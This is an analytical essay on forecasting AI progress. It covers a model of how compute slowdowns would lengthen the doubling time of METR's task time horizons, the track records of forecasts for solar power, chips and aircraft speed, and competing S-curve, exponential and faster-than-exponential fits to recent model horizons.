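Even methods that work equally well at every scale could arrive more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model based on this idea to forecast the time horizon of AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

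They first assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function that the model does not specify in advance. The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

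Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows too quickly, the denominator outpaces the numerator and growth slows. If A grows too slowly, the reverse happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate where both increase equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year. With compute growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes only months.

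The horizon grows because both training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute increases by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the research and development (R&D) budget, C and E grow at the same rate. Substituting the previous result gives

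growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

If growth in R&D compute slows from 4× a year to 2×, the horizon also grows half as fast, so its doubling time rises from seven months to 14. The next table compares this with the common assumption that algorithms would keep improving 3× a year. Both projections start with a model that can do one-hour tasks.

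| Scenario | Doubling time | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 4× a year | 7 months | 35 hours |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep improving 3× a year | 9.7 months | 13 hours |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in proportion | 14 months | 6 hours |

The effect would be larger if developers stopped increasing their spending. Compute would then grow only about 1.4× a year instead of 5×, and the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than two and a half years.

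### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The model predicts that a graph of log horizon against log training compute will be a straight line within each family of models that share the same algorithms, and that the slope γ will be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute.

They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated horizons from scores on other tests. They fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and test. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope" R² of 0.906).

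The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla loss formula to calculate how much compute each model would have needed with the best balance of size and data. With this adjustment, R² rose to 0.949.

The estimated slope was 0.454, so ten times more training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer (10^0.454). Combining this slope with past growth in horizons and training compute gives another estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5× a year, with a 95% range of roughly 2–37×. The new estimate is close to the 2024 estimate even though it includes some gains from post-training, but it depends on a slope measured in only two families.

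The results fit the theory, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider them decisive, because other theories could also explain a constant slope. All the models within a family use the same algorithms, so the comparison doesn't test the second equation and can't show whether a shortage of experimental compute would slow research.

### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. For later years up to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

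The model then forecasts that AI will reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. The delay for 80% reliability on these tasks is seven years.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate, a milestone that the trend would have reached x years after the slowdown is late by

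x × (1/s − 1)

years. If growth fell to a quarter, for example, a milestone 16 months past the slowdown would arrive four years late, and one 28 months past it would arrive seven years late.

### Assumptions behind the forecasts

The main version of the model leaves out human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which research depends on both labour and experimental compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on labour. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year. If hiring continued at that rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of the main version's 50%, giving a doubling time of nearly 13 months. The difference is small because training compute still affects the horizon directly and OpenAI was adding people much more slowly than chips. The difference could be much larger if AI systems did the research, a possibility the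 main version rules out.

A company could also shift compute from experiments to training. In one version, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Doubling that share would make the horizon about 1.37 times as long (2^0.454), equivalent to about three months of past growth. The gain would happen only once, and slower experiments would offset part of it.

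The flattening at the top matters more. It remained faintly visible after the adjustment for data, and a curve, with an R² of 0.972, fitted slightly better than a straight line. If the curve is right, each additional tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the last, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether the flattening reflects a real decline in the value of compute or a peculiarity of the largest Llama and Qwen models.

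Another weakness is the assumption that horizons grew at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the growth rate of their capability score nearly doubled in April 2024, and METR has suggested that the horizon's doubling time shortened from seven months to four at about the same time. If four months is the right starting point, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to eight months, only slightly longer than the earlier seven. But if horizon growth sped up without a matching increase in the growth of R&D compute, the two growth rates are not strictly proportional, and the forecast is less reliable.

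### If OpenAI spends more than it projected

The spending path is also uncertain, because OpenAI made its projections in 2025 and has since had much more revenue to spend. Epoch AI's estimate of about 3× annual growth for late 2026 is consistent with the forecast, which includes no major slowdown before 2028.

Higher spending has a limited effect if it raises the budget but not the budget's growth rate. In the past, the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, so doubling R&D compute in every future year would roughly double the horizon at each date. Milestones would arrive about seven months earlier on the old trend, 14 months earlier if growth had halved, and 28 months earlier if it had fallen to a quarter.

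Postponing the slowdown could matter more. In the example where growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, one more year at the old rate adds as much progress as four years at the new one, so later milestones arrive three years sooner. If OpenAI's higher spending kept compute on trend until 2030, most of the forecast delay for one-month tasks at 50% reliability would disappear, because the trend reaches them in 2029. If the spending only brought forward purchases that OpenAI had planned for 2029 or 2030, growth would slow more sharply afterwards and much of the advantage would be temporary.

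## Forecasts for solar panels, computer chips and aircraft

Most forecasts of AI's inputs run to 2030 or later, so it is too early to check them fully, but solar panels, computer chips and aircraft have longer histories. Solar installations kept growing for two decades while forecasters expected them to level off. Chips kept gaining transistors, but their clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. The speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976.

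### The IEA's solar projections

The IEA, whose projection of data-centre demand for 2025 was accurate, has a much worse record on solar power. In edition after edition, the central scenario of its *World Energy Outlook* had the solar capacity added worldwide each year staying flat or declining, but it kept growing. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the projections on one chart. Each line starts higher than the one before, because the agency had updated its starting point, and then runs roughly level.

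*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed, collects the early projections. Later ones come from two reports in the trade publication pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

| Edition | Projected solar additions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
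| 2015 | Below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | 97 GW in 2017, up from 40 GW in 2014 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The figure for 2025 is the IEA's own count, from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every edition from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar and other renewables were mostly far too low. Even its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, which assumes very ambitious climate policy, had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, and the world already installed 593 GW in 2024.

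Bias may explain part of the IEA's error, but organisations with opposite sympathies also underestimated solar growth. Unearthed suggests that the agency was politically constrained or ideologically biased. Greenpeace's own projections were also consistently too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. So were those of commercial analysts. In 2019 the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expected additions to level off at 120–125 GW a year until 2024, but the industry passed that level almost immediately, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

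### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario showed what would happen if governments kept their existing policies and renewed them when they expired. As Carbon Brief notes, the 2025 edition repeats that none of its scenarios "should be regarded as a forecast".

This defence is partly right, because policies did change. In 2008 China's government set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and the target had risen to 105 GW by the five-year plan of 2016. But governments raised their targets partly because panels had become cheaper, and the larger orders then helped manufacturers cut costs again. A scenario that holds policy constant leaves out this feedback. It can be a correct estimate of what present policies would achieve and still be a poor forecast of how many panels the world will install.

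Jonathan Koomey, who had corrected the 1999 forecast of computers' electricity use, thinks the scenarios are internally inconsistent. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, he points out that the cost of panels has historically fallen 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 400 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, about 2.6 doublings, so costs would fall by roughly half. At half the price, customers would probably buy more than 100 GW a year. Koomey suspects that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on solar and wind power, as he and his colleagues had found in an American government model.

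The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019) gave the agency's reasons. Annual additions of solar capacity had grown 27% a year over the previous five years. At that rate, they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, over six times the capacity of all the power plants built worldwide in 2015. The combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year.

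The IEA also doubted that low costs would be enough. Solar panels in the same region produce most of their electricity around midday, so each additional panel earns less once midday demand is largely met. In the agency's simulation of India, new solar plants became cheaper than coal plants by 2025 but stopped being competitive after 2030, when their share of electricity passed 10%. This is a plausible bottleneck, but it takes effect too late to explain why additions would stop growing in 2018. Batteries also ease the problem by storing midday power for the evening, and battery installations grew 40% in 2025.

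The agency cited wind power as a warning, because annual additions had dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though costs kept falling. The decline turned out to be temporary, and the world added 159 GW of wind power in 2025.

The IEA's sceptical calculation can serve as a test of simple extrapolation:

| Year | Growth of 27% a year from 2017 | Solar additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 GW | 97 GW |
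| 2020 | About 200 GW | About 135 GW |
| 2025 | About 660 GW | 605 GW (IEA) or 664 GW (SolarPower Europe) |
| 2026 | About 830 GW | 612 GW (expected) |
| 2030 | Over 2,100 GW | – |

The second figure for 2025 comes from *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), by the industry association SolarPower Europe. The extrapolation that the IEA considered implausible was almost exactly right for 2025. This was partly luck, since the same extrapolation was nearly 50% too high in 2020 and will probably be about a third too high in 2026.

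The association expects additions to fall 8% in 2026, mainly because of a sharp drop in China, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). This would be the first decline in more than 20 years. Additions would then have to grow about 36% a year to reach 2,100 GW in 2030.

The IEA is again projecting roughly flat annual solar additions. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the agency expects the world to add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, with solar making up just over three-quarters. That is about 600 GW of solar a year, the same as in 2025. The agency calls this report a forecast, so the defence it gave for its scenarios will not apply. Its past errors are a reason for doubt, but solar growth will have to slow eventually. This time the industry's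 own association also expects a pause, with growth resuming in 2027.

### Cost trends as random walks

The solar record shows that extrapolation can beat a forecast of stagnation, but it is only one case. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, hard drives, wind turbines, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

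y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per year, or drift, and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. For solar panels, μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15, so costs fell about 10% in an average year, but it was not unusual for them to rise.

In an ordinary trend line with random noise, the cost returns to the line after a bad year, whereas in a random walk the shock carries over into every later year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

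To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average change over the last m years and multiplied it by τ. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the measured drift differs from the true one. Together these give an expected squared error, in units of K², of

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the drift. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about K itself. Taking the square root gives the typical error in multiples of K:

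| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

When a forecast uses five years of data and extends well beyond five years, its errors grow almost in proportion to the horizon, because error in the estimated drift dominates. Many AI trends have about five years of data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only the data up to then, and comparing it with what followed. They did this for every possible date and for horizons of up to 20 years, producing 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors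 well. Over horizons of more than about 11 years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the central forecast for 2030 was about $0.15. That forecast was very uncertain, even though the trend had lasted more than 30 years. The formula that allows for runs of good and bad years gives a 95% range of roughly $0.02 to $1.13, and about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

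Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of a transistor fell about 39% a year, with a K (the size of year-to-year variation around the trend) of 0.24, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell about 57% a year, with a K of 0.83. Forecasts of faster progress should therefore have a wider range, and forecasts of AI that give only a doubling time omit that range.

Extrapolating the quantity of solar power worked much less well than extrapolating its cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple trend would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of total energy was around 2%. However, the IEA scenario that Farmer and Lafond criticised, in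 which solar panels provide 16% of electricity in 2050, now looks far too low. Whether forecasters underestimated solar power therefore depends on the forecast and the measure.

### Experts, energy models and cost trends

Forecasters can also ask specialists what a technology will cost. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' estimates with statistical models for six energy technologies. They checked forecasts starting from various past years against costs in 2019. On the whole, the models' central estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often.

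The models' extrapolations were more accurate than the experts' forecasts in this comparison, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread government support and market changes had altered the energy sector, so that progress was faster than past trends implied.

Energy models used in climate research did worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell about 15% a year. Over ten years, that adds up to a decline of about 80%, compared with 23% for the average projection and less than 46% for the most optimistic.

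Some of the statistical models extend the trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond did. Others use Wright's law, the relationship Koomey relied on, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two methods are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, because each doubling then takes the same time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one method makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one.

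Solar power may soon show whether costs fall with cumulative production, as Wright's law holds, or at a steady rate each year. Total capacity grew from one to three terawatts (1,000 to 3,000 GW) in about four years, doubling every two and a half years. If additions stay at 600 GW a year, the next doubling will take five years. Wright's law would then predict that costs fall 20–25% over those five years, whereas a steady decline of 10% a year would reduce them by about 40%.

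### Moore's law and the red brick wall

Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the industry kept close to that rate for decades, although engineers often could not say how they would build the chips it required.

From the early 1990s, American chip companies published a joint roadmap of the problems they needed to solve, which became an international project at the end of the decade. The roadmap assumed that transistors would keep shrinking on schedule and listed what each future generation would need, such as a thinner insulating layer or a more precise machine for printing circuits. Colours marked how close the industry was to meeting each requirement, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what was needed. In the 2001 edition, so many of the requirements from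 a few years ahead were red that engineers spoke of a "red brick wall".

The companies treated the red entries as a list of work to do. A maker of chemicals or printing machines could see what chip factories would need and when, and start developing it years before anyone ordered it. Someone who assumed present limits would hold could have concluded from the same entries that Moore's law had only a few years left.

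One of the problems was the insulator that separates a transistor's control electrode from the silicon below. By the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through it. In 2007 Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker and still do the same job. Other solutions came late. The industry had hoped to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but volume production began only around 2019. In the meantime, manufacturers used older machines and printed the finest layers in several steps, which cost more.

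Moore's law held partly because companies planned around it. This makes it weaker evidence that trends in general will continue, since most industries have no shared schedule for which problems suppliers need to solve by which year.

### The end of rising clock speeds

The same roadmap was badly wrong about clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's fastest processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2004, an increase of about 40% a year. The 2001 edition expected speeds to pass 10 GHz around 2010. Speeds stayed at 3–4 GHz for years, and the fastest desktop processors now reach only about 6 GHz, for short periods.

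The obstacle was heat. The power that a given area of chip consumes is roughly proportional to

N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors in that area, C the electrical capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If each side of a transistor becomes 0.7 times as long, twice as many fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The new power is then

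2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 1

times the old, so the chip gets faster and stays as cool as before.

By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With V constant, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2, so each generation would have produced twice as much heat per unit of area as the one before. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed and used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip.

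A 2004 Intel Pentium 4 and the Nvidia H100, the AI chip from 2022, show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Pentium 4 (2004) | H100 (2022) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 125 million | 80 billion | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 1.1 million | 98 million | 2.8 years |
| Clock speed | Up to 3.8 GHz | Under 2 GHz | None |

The number of transistors per chip stayed on Moore's schedule, but partly because the chip became seven times larger, so density grew more slowly. The clock speeds are not a fair comparison, because the H100 is a different kind of chip that does thousands of calculations at once. That design suits AI, whose calculations divide easily among many small processors. Programs that must perform their steps one after another depended on rising clock speeds, and that trend had largely ended by 2005.

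### The rising cost of each doubling

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much research was needed to keep Moore's law going. They divided the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

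"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, so productivity fell by about 7% a year. To sustain that growth, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years.

The 18-fold figure may exaggerate the difficulty, because chip companies also spend research money on new designs and products unrelated to density. A larger market also made it worthwhile to spend more on each doubling. But Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in farming and medicine too, so the pattern doesn't depend on the chip data alone.

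A straight line on a logarithmic chart can depend on growing effort that the chart doesn't show, so anyone who extends the line is assuming that the effort will keep growing. The growth of AI training compute similarly depends on spending that has risen 3.5× a year, a far steeper increase than chip research ever required.

### Aircraft speed

Aircraft became faster through a succession of engine types. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations, each of which improved until it neared its limits and was replaced by the next. A propeller aircraft set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, but propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound. By the end of 1945 a jet had reached 975 km/h. In 1976 the American SR-71 flew at about 3,530 km/h. At high speed its engines worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's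 forward motion to compress incoming air.

The aircraft speed record doubled about every 17 years between 1939 and 1976, but no jet has beaten the 1976 record. If the earlier trend had continued, the record would now be about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Alexander attributes the stop to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. The history of faster vehicles supports his explanation. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, and astronauts had been travelling at orbital speed since 1961. Governments paid for such speeds when they had a reason to, but few people needed an aircraft that fast.

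Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster well below the speed that was technically possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, other things being equal, which raises the fuel cost of flying fast. Concorde's sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over land, and only two airlines operated it. Most travellers preferred a cheap ticket to a short flight. The number of air passengers rose from roughly 300 million in 1970 to over four billion in 2019, while flight speeds barely changed.

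To find the barrier to faster airliners, a forecaster in 1970 had to compare what saving another hour was worth to a passenger with what it would cost to provide. A forecaster who examined only the physics and engineering would have found no barrier.

### Trends that ended early

Solar panels, chips and aircraft are famous examples of progress because they improved for a long time. Technologies that stalled after a few years rarely become textbook examples, so a list of well-known trends makes exponential progress look more durable than it is.

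Suppose 100 technologies begin to improve exponentially, and each has a 5% chance of stopping every year. After 30 years, about 79 have stopped and 21 are still improving. A researcher who studies only those 21 would have more than 600 technology-years of data in which no trend stopped, and might conclude that such trends almost never end.

The study by Farmer and Lafond reduces this problem but does not remove it. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the complete data, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their forecasts include technologies whose progress slowed or reversed for a while, and they conclude that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But that conclusion applies only to technologies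 that improved over the whole period.

The selection leaves out technologies that became more expensive, such as nuclear power. Commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar cells, and its cost rose about 14% a year in the data that Farmer and Lafond used. Experts were too pessimistic about solar panels, but American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. One difference that forecasters can observe in advance is whether a technology is modular, meaning that it consists of many small, similar units. The models in the comparison of methods by Meng and colleagues predict lower costs in 2030 for modular technologies than for those built as a few large plants. A solar manufacturer makes millions of panels and can improve the process continually, while a reactor builder may wait years to build another reactor.

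## Which curve fits the length of tasks AI can do

METR's time horizon has about seven years of data, compared with decades for solar panels and computer chips, and forecasters have fitted very different curves to it. Some curves level off at a few hours of human work, some keep rising at a constant rate, and one reaches infinity before 2030.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. AI models then attempt each task several times. For every model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

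p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t the time the task takes a person, and β a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of roughly 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6. A model with those values would succeed at 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only about 1.2 hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

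This logistic curve describes one model at one time. Forecasters disagree about a second curve, which plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates. The table gives some of those horizons in minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the newer set of tasks in January 2026.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
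| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 |

The last figure includes METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The other figures predate it.

The rate of growth depends on the starting date and on the tasks. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 196 days. On the newer tasks it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the original tasks it has doubled every 109 days since 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

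These differences shift forecasts by more than a year. A month of human work, about 167 hours, is five doublings away from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Models would reach it in mid-2028 if task length doubles every 196 days, or in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

METR also has few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. Its newer set has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

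Even below that level, the result depends on choices that statisticians could reasonably make differently. METR put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but the figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. It also falls, to nine hours, if METR counts every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, even though this change can only improve the model's record. The estimate falls because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

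### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

METR fits an exponential to the horizons and rejects an S-curve because it sees no sign that growth is slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes this. It fits an S-curve to the horizons, on the original tasks, of 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow by the time the paper was written.

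The paper does not state a ceiling, but a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. An inflection point around June 2025, when newly released models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

The S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 340, or about 18 minutes, for the exponential. Measuring errors in minutes favours the S-curve and makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models. Predicting half of GPT-4's true horizon of 5.4 minutes gives a squared error of about 7, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only 10% gives about 300. The S-curve's typical miss of 5 minutes is about as large as GPT-4's whole horizon.

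METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured its error on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. They acknowledge both problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

The S-curve soon proved too low. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart with a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling the curve implied. The S-curve was based on METR's original tasks and the Opus 4.6 estimate on its newer ones, but switching to the newer tasks had raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11% and for GPT-5 by 55%, far too little to explain the gap.

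One model had already passed the ceiling on the original tasks. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's list of models does not include it. That measurement was too uncertain to refute the curve on its own, with a 95% range of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people saw too early, ahead of the IEA's solar projections. But METR's seven-month exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached about 230 minutes by February 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author published a forecast of the time horizon in mid-January and considered it clearly too conservative by early March.

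### A product of several S-curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a language model's ability is the product of its basic ability, which comes from training on text, and the gain from reasoning at length before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. In their fit, basic ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and the gain from reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026.

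Suppose overall ability is the product of three technologies, each of which doubles in value every year at first. Ability then grows eightfold a year. Once the first technology levels off, ability grows fourfold a year, then twofold after the second levels off, and it stops growing after the third. The total can look roughly exponential for a long time even though each technology is approaching its limit, but growth continues only if new technologies replace those that have levelled off.

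In the theorem, all the technologies are present from the beginning, so growth can only slow down. METR's series sped up after 2024, which fits the arrival of a new component better than the gradual exhaustion of old ones. The model does not specify how often new components will arrive, and Ge and colleagues say that only someone with knowledge of the field can estimate this.

The two-part model predicted almost the same growth as METR's exponential until about July 2026, and then a plateau. Doubling every seven months would have raised the task length from 173 minutes to roughly six and a half hours by then, but Opus 4.6 passed that level in February, so the forecast was too low even before the predicted plateau began. It is hard to tell whether growth has slowed since July, because METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably.

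Ge and colleagues state a modest aim, "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present a plateau as an alternative that deserves equal attention. The failure of their curve doesn't refute this position, but it fits the pattern that Sandberg and colleagues described, in which the estimated inflection point falls close to the present.

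### The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two years. Alexander and Eli Lifland are among its authors. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its dates were close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing.

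A separate forecast supported the dates. One version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when models would reach the horizon of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The forecasters gave about 40% probability each to exponential growth and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

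A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this second curve implies. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon. With the forecasters' central values, T is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, so the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T/α, or 45 months, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

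| Months | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, about 5 working years |
| 42 | 160 hours | About 7,000 working years |
| 45 | 260 hours | Infinite |

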